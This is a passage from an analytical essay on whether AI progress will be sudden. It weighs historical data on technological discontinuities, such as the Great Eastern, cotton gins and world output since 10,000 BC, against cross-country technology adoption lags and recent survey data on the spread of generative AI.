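Jumps were also much more common in series that track a feature other than a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These 16 series averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The six series that AI Impacts classed as close to what a product is for, such as cotton cleaned per worker, contained no large jumps. This suggests that large jumps are rarer where people are trying hard to improve the thing measured, but six is a small sample. If 39% of all such series contained a large jump, a sample of six would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

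Grace calculates that the average series had a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, and that 14% of the progress in an average series came from such jumps. Applied to AI, the yearly rate implies about a 1% chance of such a jump over ten years. But if AI makes as much progress in those ten years as a typical series made in several centuries, the yearly rate probably understates the chance, and the share of progress may be the better guide. The yearly rate also depends on how much early history a researcher includes. AI Impacts gets about 0.02% when it pools the years of all its series, some of which begin with thousands of years of poor data.

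Looking only for jumps can also miss important changes. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 series, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Land speed records are an extreme case. Their average gain rose from 1.8 miles an hour each year to 164, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of the linear trend across all of them. A lasting change of this kind could matter more for takeoff speed than a single jump, because it leaves less time to respond to each later advance.

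### Why 32% is at best an upper bound

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so they are probably at least as common in its sample as in technology as a whole. It says that its results give only a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. The ten events are also not independent evidence, since four come from three closely related series about crossing the Atlantic.

Other biases would make the 32% figure too low. The researchers followed several series for only short periods, so their count misses any jumps outside those periods. They also refused to call a jump robust when the earlier data were poor, which may be one reason most of the jumps they found came after 1800, when records improve. The 32% is an upper limit only if the bias towards suspected jumps is larger than these biases. It probably is, but nobody has measured any of them.

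AI Impacts had called the base rate "extremely low" when it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. The finished count has 63 events that caused such a jump. Grace concluded that jumps, including large ones, were more common than she had thought, though "still not that common". She had treated the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but later decided that the early searches hadn't been very effective. Many of the added cases also don't look remarkable on a graph, although the formula detects them as jumps.

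The results give mixed support to the claim that large jumps are rare. Jumps of ten years appeared in more than half of the series, too many to dismiss. Jumps of a century that clearly broke a trend were much less common, even in a sample chosen to contain them.

### The choice of trend and the missing machines

The *Great Eastern*, a British passenger steamship, shows how much the size of a jump depends on the trend used to measure it. No long series exists for ships in general, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest battleships. The comparison seems fair, because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the navy's largest. Assuming ship size had been growing exponentially, AI Impacts puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of the trend by cargo capacity and 407 years by weight.

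The navy's ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and a hyperbola fits their growth well. The hyperbola for cargo capacity reaches infinity in about 1869. Measured against hyperbolic trends, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead by capacity and 13 by weight, and none of the navy's own ships jumped more than ten years ahead.

This doesn't show that the ship was ordinary. The capacity curve predicts ships of unlimited capacity by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858, however big, could be more than 11 years ahead of it. The curve was also a bad forecast, since nobody built a longer ship for about forty years.

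The result depends even on which exponential trend is chosen. The navy's largest ship grew by about 1.5% a year from 1839 to 1852, and at that rate the *Great Eastern* would have been roughly 120 years early. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studied the ship separately in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, instead measured the time until a longer passenger ship appeared. That happened in 1899, so he called the *Great Eastern* a jump of about 40 years. His method doesn't require choosing a curve, but it works only in hindsight and gives a high score to any design that people stopped pursuing.

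Shipbuilders had good reasons to stop building ships as large as the Great Eastern. It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it and the buyers used it to lay telegraph cable. Its size seems to have owed more to the ambition of its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, than to demand for ships that large.

Cotton gins illustrate a different problem, which is that a machine can look like a sudden jump when earlier ones are missing from the record. Americans often credit Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 with transforming the cotton industry. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in the weight of cotton cleaned per person per day. Two much less famous machines, a foot-powered gin recorded in 1747 and Joseph Eve's gin of 1788, each appear to be more than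 a thousand years ahead.

The researchers doubt those two figures because the data probably omit many earlier machines. In the surviving data, gins improved by only about 0.05% a year before 1747. At that rate, output takes nearly 1,400 years to double, so a machine twice as good as the last recorded one will look more than a millennium early. A few decades of small, unrecorded improvements would be enough to create that impression.

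Even for Whitney's gin, the plausible figures are for improved copies made about two years later, and nobody has a reliable figure for the original. Industry trends suggest the change was modest. Cotton production was already growing rapidly before 1793 and continued on much the same path, and some growers still used foot gins sixty years later. Angela Lakwete, the historian whose book supplied much of the data, argues that the gin's history was one of continuity.

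### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) later tried to get a base rate without searching for jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big (24% of the sample), including those in aviation, printing, radar, aluminium production and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

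This is a better sample because Wikipedia's editors didn't choose technologies for their jumps. They did mostly choose technologies that lasted, though, and perpetual motion machines are one of the few failures on the list. The ratings are also one person's impressions, often made without performance figures, and readers have disputed some of them. Sempere rated the transistor as a big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits practical. In the discussion under *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one reader replied that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than the existing type. Another cited data showing that the growth in computation per dollar hardly changed when the MOSFET appeared.

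A researcher on the AI Impacts side argued that Sempere's 24% was roughly the share of technologies that look like promising candidates, while the group's 32% was the share of promising candidates that contain a large robust jump. Multiplying the two gives 7.7%, close to Sempere's own estimate of 8%. This agreement is not very impressive, because Sempere reached 8% using a guess of one third, which was already close to 32%.

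The group had also investigated eight of the fifty technologies itself, which allowed a small direct check. Sempere had called seven of the eight big jumps, and the group had found large robust jumps in three of those seven. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 82%, which would mean that between one and ten of all 12 of his big jumps pass the stricter test.

The same researcher suggested that some of Sempere's categories were too broad. Robotics contains many separate technologies, so it could easily include a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in each of them. AI may be similarly broad, in which case a high rate of jumps would be appropriate, but most of them would affect only a small part of the field. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer is also less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

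As a reader of the gradualism discussion pointed out, Sempere's percentages cover the whole history of a technology, whereas the argument about AI is often over a jump at one particular moment, when it reaches human level. Turning his figures into a yearly rate requires a starting date. The first big jump took 1,055 years on average counting from the first mention of each technology, but 88 years counting from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, and leaving out printing. Sempere used about 1% a year for technologies that do jump, which comes to roughly 0.1% a year for technologies in general. He then raised his estimate for AI to about a 30% chance of a large robust jump at some point, and said that he hadn't done so in a principled way.

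Some critics reject this use of historical records. They argue that a researcher who searches long enough can nearly always find some measure that rose smoothly, but that the smooth trend didn't help people who were unaware of it. Shipbuilding may have advanced steadily in Europe, but European ships still shocked the Aztecs. A more recent example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages over a line that others can read. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their method in 1976, and outsiders learned only much later that British intelligence had already discovered the idea in secret.

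This is a good objection to treating a smooth graph as a guarantee of warning, but a weaker objection to the base rates themselves. If weaker versions of a technology existed, somebody was in a position to study them, which is useful to know even if most people were unaware of them. How many people are warned depends on who can see the series while it is rising.

### What tends to happen around a breakthrough

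Rick Korzekwa, another member of the project, examined more than the sizes of the jumps and describes four regularities in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022).

The first is that a new technology almost always starts out nearly useless. The first transatlantic cable failed after three weeks, and the first plane to cross the Atlantic nonstop crash-landed in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient. The clearest exception is the nuclear bomb, whose designers had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and with very little material to spare.

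Progress then tends to speed up. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. It doubled every six months for over fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960. Computer hardware is a counterexample, because it improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology.

Korzekwa also finds that less famous advances usually come shortly before a famous one. The Haber process for making ammonia, the basis of modern fertiliser, followed two other new processes within about a decade. Finally, experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Manhattan Project scientists gave very different estimates of how powerful the first bomb would be, and some expected it to fail.

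He acknowledges that the sample is weak. Most of his cases began as crowdsourced candidates for jumps, and the project favoured those with clear measures of progress. He puts the chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50%. If the four were equally reliable and independent, each would still have about an 84% chance of being mostly right.

A search for sudden jumps should favour technologies that were impressive from the beginning, so the bias probably doesn't explain why most first versions were poor. It is much more likely to explain the rapid improvement afterwards, because few people would remember a technology that started badly and never improved, and nobody would suggest it as a breakthrough.

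The first two patterns make a jump in a record weaker evidence of a jump in effects. The 1858 telegraph was more than two thousand years ahead of trend but then stopped working. If AI followed the same course, the first system with an important new ability might do little by itself, and the danger would come from how quickly people improved it. Korzekwa adds that a state spending billions could skip the stage when a new technology is of little use, as the Manhattan Project did.

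### World output since 10,000 BC

Narrow measures can jump without affecting the wider economy, which is one reason to look at world output too. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff can be applied to any period of growth. If output doubles in some number of years, an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long should already be complete. Kokotajlo checked historical estimates against this rule and found two apparent exceptions, both prehistoric.

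Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of farming, with no sign that it had previously doubled within 24,000 years. The evidence for growth before 10,000 BC is a rough extrapolation. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double, which would have taken 45,000 years at the same pace. Doubling times were already getting shorter before the Industrial Revolution, so it wasn't a similar jump.

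Nobody recorded world output in 4000 BC, and most of the figures for such early dates come from a series that the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998 by multiplying estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. He had no records of early incomes either, so he inferred them largely from population growth, on the theory that better-fed populations grew faster before modern times. The early output figures are therefore based mostly on population estimates.

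The population estimates are rough. DeLong used figures of about 7 million people in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC, and that doubling accounts for nearly all of the first exception. If the population in 4000 BC was really 10 million, it grew by only 40% in that millennium and the exception probably disappears. With estimates a thousand years or more apart, nobody can tell how quickly output rose in between.

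The same early figures are at the centre of a dispute about whether growth has been accelerating throughout history. Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), argued that more people have more ideas, which allow the world to support more people. In the simplest version of his model, the growth rate of the population *P* is proportional to its size:

d*P*/d*t* = *kP*², so *P* = 1 / (*k*(*T* − *t*))

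Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the population would become infinite at date *T*. Kremer found that growth rates rose roughly in line with population until the 1960s, when they began to fall. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the larger regions had denser populations and more advanced technology, as his theory predicts. That comparison doesn't depend on guesses about 4000 BC, but it includes only a few regions.

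David Roodman fitted a related model, with random shocks added, to world output since 10,000 BC in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his best fit, output approaches infinity around the middle of this century. He didn't take that literally, but he thought it made a future acceleration harder to dismiss.

Ben Garfinkel disagreed in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He considers the early population estimates too unreliable to show a steady acceleration. Without them, the evidence is mostly one large increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution. A single increase can look much like a hyperbola on a graph of the last ten thousand years, but it gives less reason to expect another than a steady acceleration would, since growth that sped up once for particular historical reasons will not necessarily do so again.

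Garfinkel's objection is hard to answer with the figures available, and even accepting Kremer's curve would not by itself support a fast takeoff. On that curve, a doubling that takes *n* years always follows one that took 2*n*, well within Christiano's limit of 4*n*. Growth would have to accelerate more abruptly than a hyperbola to break his rule, and the only two periods when it appears to have done so are those with the weakest data.

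## Adoption data across countries and technologies

A performance series can show when a better machine existed, but not how many people had one. That requires adoption data, which economists have collected for technologies spanning about two centuries. These data are the main evidence for the claims that technologies take decades to spread and that newer ones spread faster.

### The logistic curve

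The economic study of adoption started with hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began buying in quantity in the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, wanted to know why some parts of the country used it so much earlier and more widely than others. He fitted the same S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the figures for each state and for smaller crop reporting districts:

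*Y* = *K* / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bt*)))

Here *Y* is the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in year *t*, and *K* is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The slope *b* sets how quickly adoption approaches the ceiling, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption reaches half its ceiling when *t* = −*a*/*b*. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*b* years, or about nine years if *b* is 0.5.

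Griliches summarized the differences between areas with three numbers, which he called the origin, the slope and the ceiling. Areas had different origins partly because breeders had to develop a hybrid suited to each one, and seed companies then had to start selling it there. Griliches (1960) later reported similar curves for combines, corn pickers and other farm machines, and for doctors' use of new drugs.

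One explanation for the S shape is that people copy each other. The logistic curve is the solution to

d*Y*/d*t* = *bY*(1 − *Y*/*K*)

so adoption grows fastest when there are many users to learn from and many people who have yet to start. Another explanation is that potential users differ. A large farm may profit from a machine at a price that a small farm can't afford, so adoption rises as the price falls, even if nobody copies anybody. Both explanations can produce much the same curve, so a good fit doesn't tell a forecaster which is right. As Griliches later remarked, time in the logistic curve is "essentially exogenous". The curve has adoption rising as the years pass, without saying what makes it rise.

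The logistic curve is also hard to use for forecasting while a technology is new. When *Y* is small, the curve is almost the same as the exponential *K* exp(*a* + *bt*), so *K* and *a* can't be estimated separately from early figures. A technology that will eventually reach 10% of its possible users can look the same at this stage as one that will reach all of them.

### Why intensity of use needs another curve

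Extent of adoption is the share of possible users who use a technology at all, so it can't exceed 100%. Intensity of use is how much each adopter uses it, and has no such limit. A household that got electricity in 1920 might have run a few lamps, then bought a refrigerator, a television and an air conditioner over the next fifty years. Its electricity consumption would have kept growing, but it would have counted as one adopter throughout.

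In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. They found that technologies don't follow a logistic curve once the data include how heavily adopters use them. Growing incomes and falling prices can keep increasing use long after nearly everyone has the technology.

Most historical data combine how widely a technology was adopted with how much each adopter used it. Measuring the first alone requires surveys of individual users, which exist for only a few technologies and countries. Governments more often recorded totals, such as kilowatt-hours, tons of shipping or telephones. A researcher who wants to know when a technology reached a country has to infer the date from these totals.

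### Inferring the date of arrival

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates when a technology reached each country from how quickly growth in its use slows down. In its model, a new technology arrives as a series of improved versions. Each added version makes a much bigger difference when a country has only a few than when it already has many, so use grows very quickly just after the technology arrives, then more slowly. If use in one country is still slowing sharply while use in another has settled into steady growth, the technology probably reached the first country more recently.

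The equation they fit to each country is

*m* = *β*₁ + *y* + *β*₂*t* + *β*₃[(*μ* − 1) ln(*t* − *T*) − (1 − *α*)(*y* − *l*)] + *ε*

where *m* is the logarithm of use, *y* the logarithm of national output, *y* − *l* the logarithm of output per person, and *ε* the error. *T* is the year of arrival, which the researchers are trying to find. It appears only in ln(*t* − *T*), which rises by about 0.2 a year five years after arrival and by about 0.02 a year after fifty. The adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention.

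A country's level of use doesn't affect its lag, because each country has its own *β*₁, which absorbs differences in level. Comin and Hobijn set *μ* at 1.3 and *α* at 0.3, based on other economic research. They estimate *β*₂ and *β*₃ from American data, which they trust most, and apply the same values to every other country.

For steam and motor ships, dated from an American patent of 1788, the method gives estimated arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The 1813 estimate means American shipping grew as the model would predict if the technology had arrived that year. The estimates are not the dates of the first ships, and Robert Fulton was already running a commercial steamboat on the Hudson River by 1807.

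### Average lags of four decades

The published version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2010), covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds an average adoption lag of 45 years. The 2008 draft had an average of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for much more of this variation than differences between countries.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) used a similar method on 25 technologies and found an average lag of 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) study, added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. It found an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies in 139 countries. These similar averages don't independently confirm each other,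 because all the studies use largely the same data and model.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in the 2008 draft (years) | Average lag in the WIPO study (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 119 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
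| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | – | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | – | 7 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | – | 2 |

According to the WIPO study's abstract, adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The study's results don't support the second figure, because its only two technologies from after 2000, 3G and 4G, have an average lag of about five years. The average is about 55 years for technologies from before 1950 and about 17 years for all those since, so the 15-year figure may be for the whole period since 1950, mislabeled in the abstract.

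These averages count every country equally, however small or poor. Data from the leading countries are more relevant to a forecaster interested in where AI develops fastest. In the 2008 draft, the US adoption lag was about 15 years for cars, eight for personal computers and five for the internet.

### Arrival is not widespread use

An adoption lag does not measure how long a technology took to spread within a country after arriving there. Two countries can have the same lag even if one uses the technology ten times as much. The WIPO figures for mobile networks measure use even less directly, because they count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

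Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags shrank faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so newer technologies reached the two groups at more similar times. But the gap in how intensively the two groups used technologies widened. After adjusting for income, they estimate that average intensity outside the West was 47% of the Western level, with a larger gap for newer technologies than for older ones. Fink and colleagues found a similar average of 53%, though in their data the gap narrows for mobile networks.

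Neither study can show whether rich countries now put new technologies to full use sooner than they used to, which matters more for the speed of AI's economic effects. Fink and colleagues set the average intensity for rich countries to zero for every technology, so no trend could have appeared. They report the lack of a trend and take this as a sign of consistently heavy use.

AI's lag by this measure could be close to zero in most of the world while firms still take decades to reorganise around it.

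### Technologies and countries missing from the data

All the technologies in these studies were eventually widely adopted. Comin and Mestieri started with a dataset of 104 technologies and kept 25 that had good coverage in both rich and poor countries and data from the early stages of adoption. They assume these are representative of all the technologies invented in the period, and say they know of no better data. But a technology that only a few rich countries ever used could not have met the criteria. The average lag therefore describes only technologies that eventually spread to almost every country, and can't be used to estimate the chance that a new one will.

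Many countries are missing too. Comin and Hobijn had more than ten annual figures for only 1,278 of the 2,490 possible technology-country pairs. The method gave plausible and precise lags for 836 of these (about two thirds). In most of the other cases, it put the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. This happened when the data were noisy, when use sped up where the model predicted a slowdown, or when the figures began long after the technology had arrived. In the WIPO study, 1,275 of the 2,233 pairs (57%) were usable.

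The method fails mostly on older technologies. Comin and Hobijn got usable lags for all 60 countries with internet data, but for only 67 of 142 with telephone data. If the method's errors go in both directions, discarding impossibly early estimates makes the average lag too long. This would mostly affect older technologies, so it would exaggerate how much faster newer ones arrive.

A second gap has the opposite effect. Comin and Hobijn point out that poor countries often lack data or plausible estimates for older technologies, which tended to reach them slowly. Leaving out these cases makes the old lags look too short and the acceleration look smaller than it was. Nobody has worked out which of the two biases is larger.

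Researchers also choose which date counts as the invention. Comin and Hobijn date the internet from 1983, when its current communication protocol came into use. Counting from 1969, when its predecessor ARPANET sent its first messages, would raise the average lag from eight years to 22. Fink and colleagues date mobile phones from the first call on a portable phone in 1973, but 2G, 3G and 4G from their commercial launches. Measuring from launch leaves out the years of development, which makes the lags for the newest technologies look shorter. Each generation could also build on the previous one's masts and customers, so 4G's two-year lag looks more like the time needed for an upgrade than for the adoption of a new technology.

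The adoption lag for electric cars is measured from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric taxis were already working in London and New York in the 1890s. The data begin in 2010, 37 years after the prototype, and the estimated lag averages 37 years, with almost no variation between countries. The estimate may reflect little more than the year the data begin.

The measured adoption lag for AI would likewise depend on which starting date is used. Generative AI reached most of the world within months of ChatGPT's release in 2022, but more than sixty years after Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network.

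### How truncation imitates acceleration

Data on recent technologies are also truncated. Nobody can yet observe a 50-year adoption lag for a technology invented 20 years ago, so the average lag includes only the countries that adopted it quickly. Newer technologies can therefore appear to spread faster even if the pace of adoption hasn't changed.

Suppose that lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 45 years for every technology, old or new. If a technology is *c* years old when the data end, the average lag among countries that already have it is

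45 − *c* / (exp(*c*/45) − 1)

| Age of the technology when the data end | Countries that have it | Average lag among them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 99% | 43 years |
| 100 years | 89% | 33 years |
| 50 years | 67% | 20 years |
| 20 years | 36% | 9 years |
| 10 years | 20% | 5 years |

Adoption does not accelerate here, but a researcher who looked only at the last column would conclude that it was almost five times as fast for a technology invented 20 years ago as for one invented 200 years ago.

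The observed average for a young technology also provides very little information about the true mean. After 20 years, it would be about nine years if the true mean were 45 years and about eight if it were 20. The share of countries still without the technology is much more informative, because it would be 64% with a true mean of 45 years and 37% with a mean of 20.

Comin and Hobijn's draft does not correct for truncation, and one of its rules makes the problem worse. A country needs more than ten annual figures to be included, and the data end in 2003. Internet figures therefore have to start by about 1993, so no internet lag can be much longer than ten years. A country that got the internet in 1997 would be left out, even though its lag of 14 years would be short by historical standards. The same rule limits the lags for personal computers and mobile phones to about 20 years.

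The longest estimated lags are close to these limits. At the 99th percentile, the lag is 11 years for the internet, 19 for personal computers and 20 for mobile phones. Half of the countries with a usable estimate for mobile phones have lags of 16 years or more. Because so many estimates are just below the limit, some countries probably have lags above it.

Comin and Hobijn tested their method on simulated data for computers, and it recovered the true lags with an average error of about two weeks. This is reassuring about the calculation, but the simulated data came from the same model, and the sample was not missing any late adopters.

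Comin and Mestieri's results hardly changed when they varied their method, including by letting the curve bend differently in each country and by excluding data from after people began to abandon a technology. These checks address the shape of the curve but not the absence of some countries from the data.

Extending the data doesn't help much if the new sample favours early adopters. In the WIPO study, the figures for 4G start in 2012, three years after its launch, and the lag at the 99th percentile is only four years. The sample seems to contain hardly any countries that got 4G late, although the data run to 2023.

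### The case that the acceleration is real

Comin and Hobijn find that technologies invented ten years later arrive 4.3 years sooner after invention, on average. They call this result "remarkably robust" because all 15 technologies fit the pattern and it persists after they account for which countries have data on each technology. The pattern is almost as strong for technologies invented before 1950 as for later ones, so the digital revolution can't have started the trend.

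The earlier part of the trend is the paper's best evidence, because truncation should have little effect on technologies that have had a century to spread. The paper's rule would allow lags of up to about 108 years for cars, but 90% of the countries in the sample have lags of 67 years or less. Cars and electricity had also reached practically every country by 2003. Late adopters missing from the data therefore can't easily explain the drop from an average lag of 118 years for steam and motor ships to about 46 for cars.

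Looking at a single country avoids the problem of missing countries. The draft's figures imply that American lags averaged about 41 years for the four measures dated before 1850, 19 years for the six dated from 1876 to 1903, and seven years for the five dated from 1950 onwards. The United States had adopted all of them by 2003, so these averages leave out no late adoptions. Mobile phones and the internet had also reached nearly every country by then, which would not have happened if their true average lag were 45 years.

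Truncation can still affect which technologies are on the list. An invention of the 1970s that took 40 years to catch on could not have appeared in data ending in 2003. The green technologies in the WIPO study are examples of such slow adoption. Solar cells, which date from 1954, have an average lag of 56 years, longer than the lag for cars. The study's technologies from 1950 to 1983 have an average lag of almost 20 years, or 13 years without solar power, wind power and electric cars.

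Data on the amount of use also provide some evidence of faster spread. Comin and colleagues found that countries behind in using a technology caught up at about 4% a year on average, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This difference might be partly due to the data on newer technologies covering mostly the early years, when latecomers can make large gains from a low base.

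The evidence is much weaker for the most dramatic claim, that adoption lags shrank about six times as fast after 1990. Fink and colleagues estimate that lags fell by 0.9% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7% for those invented afterwards. The second figure comes from three successive generations of mobile network, 2G, 3G and 4G, and depends heavily on the very short lag for 4G.

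Newer technologies probably do reach countries sooner, but the size of the change since about 1970 is uncertain. Adoption lags in rich countries have also fallen more slowly over the long run than the worldwide averages suggest. Comin and Mestieri estimate that lags in Western countries shrank by about 0.76% for each year later that a technology was invented. At that rate, the lag for a technology invented in 2020 would be only about a fifth shorter than for one invented in 1990.

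## Surveys of AI use compared with earlier technologies

Economists had to infer from national totals when older technologies reached each country, but researchers can ask people whether they use AI. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. They compared the answers with those from government surveys on computers and the internet.

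The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey that has run since 2020. A survey company, Qualtrics, invites people from a panel of about 15 million so that the sample resembles the working-age population in age, sex, education, income and region. The August and November 2024 waves received about 10,300 responses. The panel isn't a random sample of Americans, so the researchers weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. The weighted results are nationally representative on the characteristics used for weighting, but people who join online panels may still be more interested in technology than others of the same age and education.

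Bick and colleagues checked for this by running the same questions on a different online panel in December 2024. In that panel, 40.7% of adults used generative AI, compared with 39.6% in their own survey. They also compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, and Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year. The Pew comparison is more reassuring, because two online panels could have the same bias.

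### Lining up the launch dates

In October 1984, the government began asking workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" Bick and colleagues modelled their question on it: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They first explained the term and asked whether respondents had heard of it. About a quarter of respondents had not heard of it and skipped the remaining questions.

The researchers counted years from each technology's first mass-market product, and chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They used the IBM PC (August 1981) for computers, the opening to commercial traffic (April 1995) for the internet, and ChatGPT (November 2022) for AI.

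Two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.6% of adults used generative AI, while about 20% used a computer three years after the IBM PC came out. Internet use rose from about 20% in its second year to 60% in its seventh, so it probably passed 39.6% after about four and a half years.

Bick and colleagues found that 26.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, close to the 25% who used computers at work in 1984. Overall use was higher for AI because more people used it outside work (34%, compared with 5% for computers).

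### From "as fast as" to "faster than" the PC

Bick and colleagues changed their comparison with the PC at work as they revised their paper. In the first version, from September 2024, they used only the August survey wave, in which 39.4% of adults and 28.0% of workers used generative AI. In that version's abstract, they described adoption as faster than that of the PC and the internet, without separating work from other use. In the February 2025 revision, they added the November wave, which lowered the share of workers using generative AI to 26.5%, and described work adoption as being as fast as the PC's.

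An October 2025 revision raised the overall share for late 2024 to 45% but still called work adoption "as fast as" the PC's. The article published in *Management Science* has the same headline figures but calls work adoption "faster".

The figures changed because the researchers re-estimated surveys they had already carried out. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the current data series from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), puts the August 2024 share at 33.3% of workers, more than five points above the figure they first published for the same wave. They also raised their estimate of overall use from 39.4% to 44.6%. The answers were the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers selected, classified or weighted them, but the notes to the series don't give the reason.

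Under the new estimates, about 32% of workers used generative AI in late 2024, seven percentage points above the 1984 figure for computers. The old estimate was 1.5 points above that figure. The October revision already included the higher figures, so the final change in wording reflected a different reading of them. Even in July 2026, the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* said AI was spreading "as rapidly as" PCs had in the 1980s.

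The 2024 data alone are weak support for either phrase. The second online panel put work use at 27.1%, which was close to the old estimate but would be well below the new one unless the same revision also raised the panel's figure. Later data are much clearer. Bick and colleagues found that 40.7% of workers used generative AI in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 25% who used computers three years after the IBM PC's release. That difference is about three times the size of the revision.

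### Individual use, working hours and firms

In the latest wave of the survey, from May 2026, use at work was 45.2%. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 61.8% of adults use generative AI for any purpose. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), only about a quarter of users use it every day, which would be about 15% of adults.

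Other surveys found different levels of AI use at work. Half of employed adults used AI at work in February 2026, and 13% used it daily, according to a Gallup poll described in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports a Census Bureau figure of about 55%. Two of the three work surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows show continued growth, and the third shows a recent fall.

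The Census Bureau also asks firms about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could reasonably have said no. Since then, it has asked about use "in any of its business functions", so the same bakery should now say yes.

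Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, report that under the old question the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. Under the new question, the share began at 17% and reached 24% by October 2026. The change of wording therefore added about seven points almost at once, more than the rise over the previous two years. Allen finds that the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing when the question changed. A chart that joined the two series would show a sudden jump in adoption caused mostly by the new wording.

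The table combines these figures with Allen's figures on daily use and with figures on weekly use and working hours from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| US measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Points gained per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6%, August 2024 | 61.8%, May 2026 | 9.8 | 20% |
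| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3%, August 2024 | 45.2%, May 2026 | 6.8 | 19% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2%, August 2024 | 39.2%, May 2026 | 6.3 | 21% |
| Workers who used it daily in the past week | 9.1%, November 2024 | 12%, November 2025 | 2.9 | 32% |
| Working hours assisted by it | 4.1%, late 2024 | 6.3%, May 2026 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6%, late 2024 | 2.2%, May 2026 | 0.4 | 24% |
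| Firms using AI, old question | 3.7%, September 2023 | 10%, October 2025 | 3.0 | 61% |
| Firms using AI, new question | 17%, November 2025 | 24%, October 2026 | 7.6 | 46% |

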